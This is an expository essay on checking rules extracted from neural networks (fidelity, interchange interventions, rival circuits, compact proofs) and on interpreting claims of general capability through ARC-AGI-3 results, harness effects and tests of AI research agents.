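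A more optimistic reading of this record is that language models contain many short rules that researchers cannot yet isolate. The programs recovered from small transformers and the tensor product structure in larger models' vectors both make this plausible. As Kowalska and Kwaśnicka observe, most research has covered only fragments of a network, so the failure to find a complete rule is weak evidence that none exists.

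On the other reading, much of what a language model knows has no short description. Lindsey and colleagues call the complexity behind even simple responses their most consistent finding, and think that only an "overwhelmingly large causal graph" could describe it faithfully. Ameisen and colleagues measured how much one graph lost as they made it smaller. The prompt ended with an unfinished acronym, and completeness is a score for how much of the important influence in the graph comes from features rather than from unexplained corrections:

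| Parts kept in the graph | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

No small group of parts accounts for nearly everything, even for one word of output. The table still doesn't show which of the two readings is correct, because a better set of features might reach the same completeness with fewer parts.

A counting argument shows that some knowledge cannot have a short rule, however good the extraction tools are. Suppose a model stores n unrelated yes-or-no facts. There are 2ⁿ possible sets of answers but only 2ⁿ − 1 descriptions shorter than n binary digits, so at least one set cannot be described in fewer than n digits. Fewer than one set in 500 has a description at least ten digits shorter than n.

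Real facts are often related, so they can be described more briefly. Most large Canadian cities are mainly English-speaking, so a general rule with exceptions such as Montreal is shorter than a full list. But the exceptions still have to be listed, and a model trained on much of the web has learned an enormous number of them. Lists like those of Friedman and colleagues may therefore be close to the best possible description of some features.

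The counting argument does not explain the results for addition, which has a short rule that children learn in school. If a model uses thousands of neurons and several overlapping patterns to add two-digit numbers, the reason is how it learned to add. A rule that faithfully describes the model's method could be long even with perfect extraction tools.

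## Checking that an extracted rule is what the network computes

Any extracted rule, short or long, needs to be checked against the network. There are four ways to do this, listed roughly from weakest to strongest. The first compares the rule with the network on inputs from the same source as the training data. The second makes the same comparison on inputs from a different source. The third is an intervention, which changes something inside the network and tests whether the output changes as the rule predicts. The fourth is a proof that the rule matches the network on every input in a stated range.

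### When the mix of inputs changes

Suppose a rule always agrees with the network except on one kind of input, where it always disagrees. If that kind makes up 1% of the test inputs, the rule's fidelity is 99%. If it makes up 40% of the cases the network meets in use, fidelity falls to 60%, although neither the rule nor the network has changed. More generally, let p be the share of inputs of the difficult kind, f₁ the fidelity on them and f₀ the fidelity on all others. Then

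fidelity = (1 − p) · f₀ + p · f₁

A single fidelity figure therefore applies to only one mix of inputs. A small test can also miss the problem. If the difficult kind makes up 1% of inputs, a random sample of 100 contains none of them about 37% of the time. A sample of about 300 reduces that risk to 5%.

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) showed in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* that this happens with common ways of simplifying a network. They trained two-layer transformers on strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep, and tested whether the networks could choose the right closing bracket. The networks were almost perfect on new arrangements of brackets and about 75% accurate on strings with deeper nesting than in training.

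To find out how the second attention layer located the matching opening bracket, the researchers reduced its vectors to a few dimensions, a common first step towards stating a rule. With only four dimensions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements. On new arrangements, the original still did well, but the simplified network often gave different answers. Someone who studied only the simplified network would have concluded that the original generalised worse than it did.

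Another simplification, which made the layer attend to only one position at a time, had the opposite effect. The simplified network matched the original except on deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. A simplified account can therefore make a network look better or worse than it is on unfamiliar inputs.

Friedman and colleagues also trained larger networks on Java code and tested them on other programming languages. Simplifying one attention head reduced agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and as little as 61% in the other languages. Agreement on more deeply nested Java code did not fall noticeably, possibly because the surrounding code contains other clues to the right bracket. They suggest that simplification keeps the features that vary most and loses weaker ones that matter mainly on unfamiliar inputs. Simplifying the network with more varied data might reduce the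 gap, but would not help with features that remain weak.

### Changing a variable inside the network

Even if an extracted rule matches a network's output on every possible input, it may not describe how the network computes that output. XOR, for example, returns 1 if exactly one of two bits, a and b, is 1. One method calculates "a or b" and "a and b", then returns 1 if the first is true and the second is false. Another calculates "a but not b" and "b but not a", then returns 1 if either is true. Both methods give the same output for all four inputs, so testing outputs alone cannot show which one a network uses.

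Causal abstraction is a framework for making this distinction. A rule counts as a description of the network if changing a variable in the rule has the same effect on the output as making the matching change in the network. The usual test is an interchange intervention. For a carry in addition, it works like this:

1. Choose two inputs, a base such as 42 + 31 and a source such as 28 + 15.
2. Calculate the carry from the last column in each. It is 0 in the base and 1 in the source. Using the source's carry in the base sum changes the rule's answer from 73 to 83.
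3. Run the network on both sums. Copy the part of the representation that supposedly holds the carry from the source run into the base run, and let the network finish.
4. Compare the outputs. The network passes if it also answers 83.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such pairs on which the rule and the network agree. Dalton ran this type of test by swapping a language model's carries, and most of the swaps failed.

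A variable may be spread over many numbers in the representation, so researchers usually need an alignment map, an invertible function φ that rewrites the representation in new coordinates. If the first k coordinates stand for the variable, the altered representation is

h′ = φ⁻¹(first k entries of φ(h_source), remaining entries of φ(h_base))

Distributed alignment search trains φ so that the network's outputs match the rule's. The original version of the method only allows φ to rotate or reflect the space. After training φ, researchers measure accuracy on pairs they did not use in training.

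### Several explanations for one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual checks lead to a unique explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit.

They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to assign each unit a logical operation that fitted its activity, and found 45,543 such interpretations across the circuits, an average of about 536 per circuit. They also worked in the other direction, starting from two different algorithms for XOR and searching for groups of units that passed every interchange intervention. This gave 159 ways to match an algorithm to the network, with at least one for each algorithm.

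Larger networks had more explanations. As the number of units per hidden layer rose from two to five, the median number of circuit interpretations grew from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches between algorithms and units grew from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, up to four functions, perhaps because this left the network less spare capacity.

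These counts exaggerate the problem for someone who only wants the rule, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two explanations. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise they added, which leaves few tests to separate rival explanations. But two different algorithms passed every intervention in the same network, and location does not explain that. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, so the problem is not limited to the smallest networks.

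One reply is that an explanation need not be unique if it predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it. Physicists, for instance, use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different quantities but make the same predictions. This reply is reasonable as long as the rival explanations also agree in their predictions. If they predict different outputs on a new kind of input, at least one of them is wrong there, and testing the network on those inputs can show which.

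People who want a single explanation can add stricter requirements. Choosing the smallest circuit was not enough in these experiments, and it would be odd to reject a very different explanation just because it has one more unit. Méloux and colleagues suggest combining several criteria and requiring evidence that the omitted parts have no effect.

Different circuits may also be different descriptions of the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models for one task, continuing a sequence by copying an earlier occurrence of it. They used common tokens for some circuits and rare tokens for others. The circuits contained different connections, but circuits found with one group of tokens also worked on the other groups. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared by most groups kept at least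 99% of the circuits' performance.

Other 2026 results are less reassuring. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that its circuits were not interchangeable and that claims about them changed with reasonable choices in the analysis. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative groups were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. Whether rival circuits matter seems to depend on the model and the task, so researchers need to test this each time.

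How researchers score a circuit can also hide differences. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of every part in the circuit, even those the search did not select. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

### When the mapping does the work

The result of an interchange test depends on the alignment map as well as the network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limits on the map, any algorithm for a task can pass every interchange test on any network that solves the task. The proof assumes that all the inputs can be listed, that every input has its own representation at each layer, that each layer has some representation leading to each output, and that the algorithm's steps can be matched to the order of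 the layers.

The reason is roughly that every input has its own representation, so a flexible enough map can identify the input, calculate the algorithm's variable and store it in the chosen coordinates. After the swap, the inverse map can produce a representation that makes the network give whatever answer the algorithm requires. The map then carries out the algorithm, and the network only encodes the input and produces the output.

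The researchers confirmed that this can happen in practice. They gave language models sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm had one variable, which recorded the order of the names. With a powerful non-linear map, it passed 100% of the tests on untrained models with random weights. But in a separate task about whether pairs of inputs were equal, one of three algorithms stayed near 50% with every map. A map that exists in theory may therefore be impossible to learn in practice.

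The map for the sentences also failed on names that were not in its training data. This suggests that a good safeguard is to leave out whole kinds of input when fitting the map and then test it on those. McCoy and colleagues did something similar by leaving out pairs of words and roles. Another safeguard is to repeat the procedure on an untrained copy of the network. If the algorithm fits that copy equally well, the result is not evidence of anything learned in training.

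Most researchers allow only linear maps, which cannot perform such elaborate calculations. In the experiment with names, linear maps came close to a perfect score only after the model had learned the task in training. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adds that no pretrained large language model was then known to use a non-linear representation of a causal variable, although small recurrent networks do. Some researchers restrict the maps further. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), for example, uses linear maps that cannot lengthen a vector. But each restriction assumes something about how networks store information, which is partly what the test was meant to find out.

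Linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes maps that link two unrelated directions in a representation. Suppose one number records the gender of a sentence's subject, −3 for a man and 3 for a woman, but no later layer uses it. A second number determines the verb, with "is" for negative values and "are" for positive ones. "The man next to the counter" is then represented as (−3, −1), and "the woman next to the counter" as (3, −1).

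If the map treats the direction (1, 1) as the variable, copying it from the second sentence into the first adds 3 to both numbers, giving (0, 2), and the network writes "are". Gender appears to control the verb, even though the network never uses it. In this invented case, copying between two sentences about women would expose the mistake, because nothing changes and the network still writes "is". But the researchers used linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations and found such false variables in real models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

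Makelov and colleagues had already warned in 2023 that interventions might activate normally dormant pathways. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that even sensible explanations can count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition, and that the practical examples resulted from how they trained and evaluated their interventions. The newer examples are harder to dismiss because the direction that controls the verb is active in ordinary use. A rule that claims to describe the network's steps must still pass intervention tests, but passing them is not enough to establish that claim.

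### What a proof can guarantee

Tests cover only the inputs that somebody tries. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used their understanding of small transformers to prove how accurate they are over a whole range of inputs. They trained 151 transformers from different random starting weights, each with a single attention head and no MLP. Each network received four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and had to return the largest.

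All the networks worked in much the same way. The head attended more to larger numbers, with attention growing by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and copied the number it attended to most. Four numbers with 64 possible values each give 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so the researchers could test them all. With 20 numbers, there would be about 10³⁶ inputs, which is too many to test.

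A shorter proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. In the input 12, 50, 7, 31, the largest number is 50 and the last is 31. The network must be right on this input if it is right on every input that ends in 31 and fills the other places with 50 and copies of either 12 or 7, but not both. The proof therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers.

Even shorter proofs replace parts of the network with approximations and assume the worst about whatever the approximations leave out. The bounds in this table are averages over the 151 networks:

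| Method of proof | Approximate number of calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Use approximations, with careful bounds | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Use approximations, with simpler bounds | 2 million | 34.9% |

Checking only three different numbers makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five points. The next simplification shortens the proof much less and lowers the guaranteed accuracy far more. The guarantee falls because the proof has to allow for errors that do not occur, even though the networks themselves are as accurate as before.

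The last two rows differ in how they combine worst cases. If two terms in a sum depend on the same number, taking the worst value of each term separately can amount to giving that number two different values at once. The more careful method first separates the part that depends on the shared number.

The correct rule for this task is to return the largest number, so the network's accuracy is also that rule's fidelity. The second proof guarantees that the rule gives the same answer as an average network on at least 95.31% of all inputs. It doesn't prove that the network reaches its answers the way the researchers described, but a better description leads to a stronger guarantee. Among proofs of the same length, the bound was usually tighter when the network's attention was closer to the simple pattern the proof assumed. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as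 a way to grade explanations from other methods.

The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. Small errors in different parts of a network often partly cancel out, but one cannot assume this in a proof without justifying it. When Gross and colleagues approximated several matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. The problem is likely to get worse with more layers, and they did not test networks with MLPs or layer normalisation. More recently, *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proposed automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

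### Why checking can be intractable

Some checks are hard for any method. Suppose someone claims that a few fixed inputs guarantee a network's output, whatever the other inputs are. For a single unit that adds weighted inputs, you can check this by giving every other input its least favourable value and calculating the result once. For a decision tree, you can follow the branches that the fixed inputs allow and see whether they all end in the same output.

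A deeper network can encode a logical puzzle. Each input represents a statement that is true or false, each hidden unit checks one condition, and the output is 1 only if every condition holds. Proving that the output is always 0 then means proving that the puzzle has no solution. All known methods for doing this take exponential time in the worst case, and 100 inputs have about 10³⁰ combinations.

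*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló et al., 2020) showed that explaining single decisions is harder for neural networks than for linear models or decision trees. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) extends this kind of analysis to a model's overall logic.

Searching for circuits has similar limits. A program can remove one connection at a time until no single remaining connection can be removed, but a different order might lead to a smaller circuit. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) proved that many problems, including finding the smallest circuit, are intractable in the worst case.

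These results make it unlikely that any efficient method works on every possible network, but some trained networks may still be easy to explain. The proofs use networks built to contain difficult puzzles, and training on an ordinary task may produce something much simpler. For example, all 151 networks that returned the largest number had the structure that made short proofs possible. A method that works on one network may still fail on another, so each extracted rule needs its own evidence.

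### What to report about an extracted rule

Anyone who publishes an extracted rule should first state the range of inputs it covers. They should also report fidelity separately for ordinary inputs, inputs from other sources and any kind of input on which the rule does badly. An overall threshold, such as the 90% match that Huang and colleagues required, is less useful by itself because it doesn't show where the rule and the network disagree. Accuracy alone is even less informative, as shown by the transformer that predicted orbits without a single law of gravitation.

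A report of an intervention test should name the variables changed, the success rate, the kind of alignment map and the result of the same procedure on an untrained network. If the rule comes from a circuit, readers also need to know which connections the researchers kept when they scored the circuit. Benchmarks such as MIB (2025) compare methods for finding circuits, but each rule still needs its own checks, even if the method that found it has a good average score.

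Finally, the report should list the rival rules that the researchers tested and the evidence against each, preferably from inputs where the rules give different answers. In an invented example, a report describes a network for five-digit addition that seems to ignore incoming carries. This rule matched the network on 98% of 10,000 random sums but only 61% of six-digit sums, so it covers only five digits. Swapping carries between runs gave the predicted answer in 93% of pairs, compared with 4% in an untrained network. The extracted rule and the school method of addition gave different answers on 1,700 of the random sums, and the network agreed with the extracted rule on 1,500 of them.

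## Judging claims about general capability

Transfer tests and extracted rules concern what a network does with particular kinds of input. A claim that a system is generally capable covers far more, and people use "general" in at least three senses. Breadth is the number and variety of tasks a system does well. Transfer is success on kinds of task absent from its training. Learning efficiency is how little experience a system needs to become good at something new.

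OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) in terms of economic work, as EconoTimes (2026) points out, so its definition mainly measures breadth. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues for measuring intelligence by learning efficiency. ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet later co-founded, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

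The same system can get very different ratings in these senses. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines results from many kinds of task in its Intelligence Index. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games from ARC Prize, rewards learning a game in few moves. The index scores below come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch post for a model released in September 2026, and the game scores come from ARC Prize's tests with its own standard software:

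| Model | Intelligence Index, version 4.1.1 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 60.9 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 63.1 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 61.2 | 62.7% |

The three models have almost the same breadth rating, but Astra's score on the games is eight times Sol's. Breadth ratings also depend on which tasks are averaged. On the same version of the index, Claude Fable 5.1 was 4.5 points ahead of Astra. On version 5 it was eight points behind, according to figures in Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026).

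A system with no breadth can still do well on a test of general reasoning. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million parameters that was built only for the first ARC test and trained only on data from it. The network solved about 76% of the test's public puzzles.

### Four views of what general capability requires

Chollet argues that a fair measure of intelligence has to account for what each system knew beforehand and how much it practised. With enough training data or hand-written rules, a system can become excellent at almost any fixed task, however poor it is at learning. Suppose one program reaches a certain level at a game after 50 matches and another reaches the same level after 50 million. Both would score the same on a test of skill, but the first will probably adapt much sooner if the rules change.

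Gary Marcus argues that general capability needs explicit symbol manipulation. A rule such as "the output equals x" contains a variable, so it applies to every value of x without separate evidence for each one. A network has to learn from examples to treat all values the same way, and it may fail to, as networks trained only on numbers ending in 0 did in Marcus's copying task. He favours hybrid systems, in which neural networks handle perception and similarity while symbolic parts handle exact rules. Engineers already build such systems when they let a language model call a calculator.

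Yann LeCun, one of the researchers who showed that new images almost always fall outside the convex hull of the training data, objects to language models in particular. Text describes the world only indirectly, and a network can become good at predicting the next word without learning to predict what an action will do. LeCun thinks that intelligent systems need a world model, learned largely from video and other sensory data, so that they can compare the likely results of several plans before acting. He has also argued that errors accumulate when a model writes one token at a time. If each token has an independent probability e of taking the answer irreversibly off course, an answer of n tokens stays on course with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. For e = 1% and n = 100, that probability is 37%. A model that notices and corrects its mistakes can do much better, because those errors are not irreversible.

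Supporters of broad training can reply that transfer in the strict sense is unnecessary because most useful work resembles something people have done before. A developer can collect examples of such work, train the model on tasks whose answers a program can check, and supply tools for steps that must be exact. Training in one domain sometimes improves performance in another, and a harness can divide an unfamiliar task into familiar pieces.

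The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) concedes much of this, stating that current reasoning models can automate any domain where the underlying model has enough knowledge and answers can be checked exactly. The remaining dispute is about domains that lack the knowledge or the exact check, and about the resources needed to cover them one by one.

### What ARC-AGI-3 asks for

ARC Prize's first two tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, use puzzles made of coloured grids. A few pairs of grids illustrate a hidden rule, and the system has to apply the rule to another grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers are useless, but a model can still practise on puzzles of the same kind. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning, repeating the process millions of times.

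The foundation believes something like this happened, intentionally or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC puzzles use those colours for those numbers, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor what the numbers meant.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal, so the player has to experiment to learn how the game behaves, guess what counts as winning and plan how to achieve it. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

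The designers tried to make each game new. They excluded words, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go", and avoided similarities to existing video games. They also compared the games by writing programs to solve them. If one program could solve two games and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions joined together, the games were probably too similar. Only 25 games are public. Another 110 are private, and they are harder and deliberately different from the public ones. One contestant in ARC Prize's 2026 competition found that results on the public games did not reliably predict leaderboard results, as one would expect if the two sets differ.

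These precautions limit how closely a game resembles others in the set or published games. They cannot show what a commercial model was trained on. A company could generate its own games in the same format and train a model on them. The foundation calls this domain-specific overfitting and tries to discount it.

The score rewards learning in few moves. If a typical successful person takes h moves to finish a level and the model takes a, the model scores (h/a)² for that level, with a limit on the credit for using fewer moves than the person. A model that takes twice as many moves as the person scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count more, so the levels in a five-level game have weights from 1 to 5. A model that matches people on the first three levels, takes twice as many moves on the fourth and fails the fifth scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or about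 47%.

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but this doesn't mean an average person scores 100%. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them completed every level. The human baseline also leaves out people who failed a level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from records of play that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

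The best model at the release in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Semafor reported that Chollet said in advance that any rapid improvement would represent real progress towards AGI.

### The same model at 62.7% and 99.9%

In July, OpenAI found that ARC Prize's test harness was partly responsible for GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time from a record of moves and brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, it also deleted the oldest moves. OpenAI changed two settings, one to keep the reasoning and one to summarise old material instead of deleting it, and Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

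In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in both ways on private games. Its Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed for its models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six levels of reasoning effort, including these:

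| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Provider Adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly matters. With the Standard harness, more reasoning usually raises the score, although the model did better with none than with a little. This is plausibly because a model that retains its earlier conclusions doesn't need to work them out again before every move. The best run with the adapter also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

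The 99.9% did not come from coaching. The adapter contains no strategies for the games, and OpenAI says that its settings do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3. Researchers at Duke University did coach a model, using a harness built around a few public games. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The harness's help evidently didn't carry over from one game to the other, whereas Astra succeeded with the Provider Adapter on almost all the private games.

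The Standard score is the right one for comparing models under equal conditions, but the adapter score is a better estimate of what a customer can achieve with Astra through OpenAI's own interface. There is also a case for using the adapter score in comparisons with people, since human testers did not forget their reasoning after every move. However, ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to manage with the minimal interface and decide for itself what to write down.

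OpenAI's launch post said that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 and listed its 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, with a footnote about the harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that the fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%. That is correct, though the improvement is still very large. The harness alone does not explain the 99.9%, because Sol had scored only 38.3% with similar settings, even on the easier public games.

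Other companies have reported similar effects from harnesses. Strands Agents claims 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 with its own software, compared with an official score of 30.16%. A vendor's score for its own product is hard to interpret without independent tests on private games. ARC Prize has released a program that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

OpenAI was more cautious about AGI than some headlines suggested. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI president Greg Brockman told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", but he left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Android Authority noted that OpenAI was not officially calling the model AGI.

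ARC Prize described Astra as a step change and as meaningful progress towards generalisation, but did not call it AGI. The games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed mechanics and definite goals, and they lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. When the foundation launched the test, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. A test can be useful even if passing it is necessary for AGI but not sufficient, and the foundation announced the limits of this one before it knew the result, although critics can fairly complain that a test whose makers always plan a harder successor will never certify anything.

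### How the four views fare

The results support Chollet's claim that systems differ greatly in how well they learn new tasks, even when their breadth is similar. They also refute his foundation's expectation that people would keep needing fewer moves than AI. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

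However, moves are only one kind of experience, and this score doesn't count thinking, internal simulation or training. Astra's cheapest run cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 per game, while ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. So although Astra is more efficient than people in moves, it costs much more per game. Their total experience is harder to compare, since people also bring years of practice with moving objects and pursuing goals.

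ARC Prize found that Astra's notes used a compact notation that the model had invented for each game, with abbreviations for objects, positions and planned sequences of changes. In a third harness, which let it run code, Astra wrote a program for finding routes through a maze, then added rules for combat and moving guards, and compared its predictions with what happened. This is good evidence that symbols are useful for learning unfamiliar games. But the designers of the games did not supply the notation, which counts against Marcus's stronger claim that people must build the symbolic machinery in. A defender of Marcus could reply that a language model with a notepad or a code interpreter is already a hybrid. If so, his recommendation has largely succeeded, and the remaining disagreement is about terminology.

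There is also more direct evidence that symbolic methods can improve on a neural system alone. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger present a program without any neural network that scores 13.33% on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. They combined it with the neural system that had won the 2025 competition with 24%, and report 31.53% for the pair. The 24% and 31.53% scores come from different years of the contest, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Large language models have since scored much higher, with 95.0% for Astra in OpenAI's table, though ARC Prize's suspicion about practice on similar puzzles applies to such scores.

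ARC-AGI-3 tests much of what LeCun says language models lack. Astra had to discover what its actions did, predict their results and plan ahead, and it succeeded in games that require many correct moves in a row. The claim that a system built on a language model cannot do these things at all is no longer tenable. The result does less to weaken LeCun's argument about the physical world, because a grid with 16 colours, a handful of possible moves and no chance events is far simpler than a kitchen, where a robot has to deal with continuous motion and incomplete information.

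Those who favour broad training can explain the result in two ways. Astra may have learned how to learn by training on an enormous variety of tasks, which would mean that broad training produced the transfer they consider unnecessary. Or its training may have included many similar games, so that the private games were new only in their details. OpenAI's assurance covers the harness settings but not the training data, and ARC Prize's analysis does not address the question. The score is strong evidence that Astra learns such games efficiently, but weaker evidence that it would efficiently learn a wholly unfamiliar kind of task.

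Later releases have kept adding breadth, but unevenly. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra, launched on 17 November, scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional assignments, at less than a third of the cost. In *AI #197*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz judged the new model more intelligent but in many ways less useful, and he continued to work mostly with another model.

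### Research questions without an answer key

A player of ARC-AGI-3 always finds out when a level is complete, but nobody can supply such a signal in advance for open-ended research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on this kind of work with questions from two unpublished AI papers that had been submitted to a major conference, so the agents could not find the answers online or remember them from training.

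Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and further credit for experiments. It could search the web, delegate work to other agents and ask AI reviewers for criticism. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, and ran hundreds of experiments and checks. Both authors found the agents' first ideas similar to their own, but they rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

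The agents failed mostly through poor judgement. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both abandoned their most ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments and left more than half of their model budget unspent. Over fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the problems that the human experts later considered most serious, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. The reviewer might eventually provide a signal for training better agents, but because both papers were bad, the study cannot show whether it recognises quality or rejects everything.

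Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders had also already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness and saw nearly all the same failures, which makes it less likely that the first harness caused them. They did not test Astra, so the combined results don't show that one model masters new games but cannot do research.

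In mathematics, by contrast, OpenAI reports that Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, improving on a recent bound of 240. The problem was unsolved, so it was clearly difficult and new, but others can check a proof step by step. This fits ARC Prize's view that current methods work best where exact feedback exists, though it does not show that the limit is permanent.

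### Which inferences hold

If a model solves a problem but fails on a slightly changed version, it probably does not apply a rule that covers both, but this does not show that its training method cannot produce such a rule. Among the sorting networks that differed only in their starting weights, some handled longer lists and others did not. One of the research agents made the same mistake as many critics of neural networks when it tried a few signals from inside a network, found that none worked, and concluded that no internal signal could. The expert who graded its paper called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

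A failure may not show that the model lacks the ability. Sol's score on the public games almost tripled when the model could remember its own reasoning, without any change to its weights. Before interpreting a low score, a tester should check that the model received the information it needed and could keep it. If the model still fails under several reasonable set-ups, it is much more likely to lack the rule.

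A high score shows transfer only to the extent that someone controlled what was new to the model. CLIP looked robust to sketches until researchers removed sketches from its training data, and Cognizant's small network did well on puzzles after training on the same family of puzzles. For a commercial model, the best available evidence comes from tasks that were designed after its training ended and differ in kind from public examples. Even then, a good result supports a claim about tasks of comparable novelty, and the claim weakens as the tasks become less similar to those in the test.

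Whether researchers can extract a rule from a system does not show how general its capability is. Nobody has written down the rule by which Astra learns a game, but it still learns games. Researchers can explain in detail how small networks do modular addition, but those networks can do nothing else.

Without an explicit rule describing how a network works, people have to rely mainly on test results to predict its behaviour on unseen inputs. Test results are enough when those inputs come from the same source as the test, but they provide little evidence about inputs from another source. A rule that someone has checked against the network's internals can help predict behaviour on those inputs. For example, researchers used a bracket-counting circuit to predict that long lists would cause errors.

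Astra's notes state the rules of a game in readable form, but they describe the game, not the network. A model's account of its own method can also be wrong, as Claude's explanation of how it does addition was. One could test whether the system uses the notes by changing an entry, such as the position of a control, and checking whether its next moves change to match. If they do, the notes are part of how the system plays that game. They would still not show how the system arrived at them, so they could not be used to predict in which new games it would write down the wrong rules.
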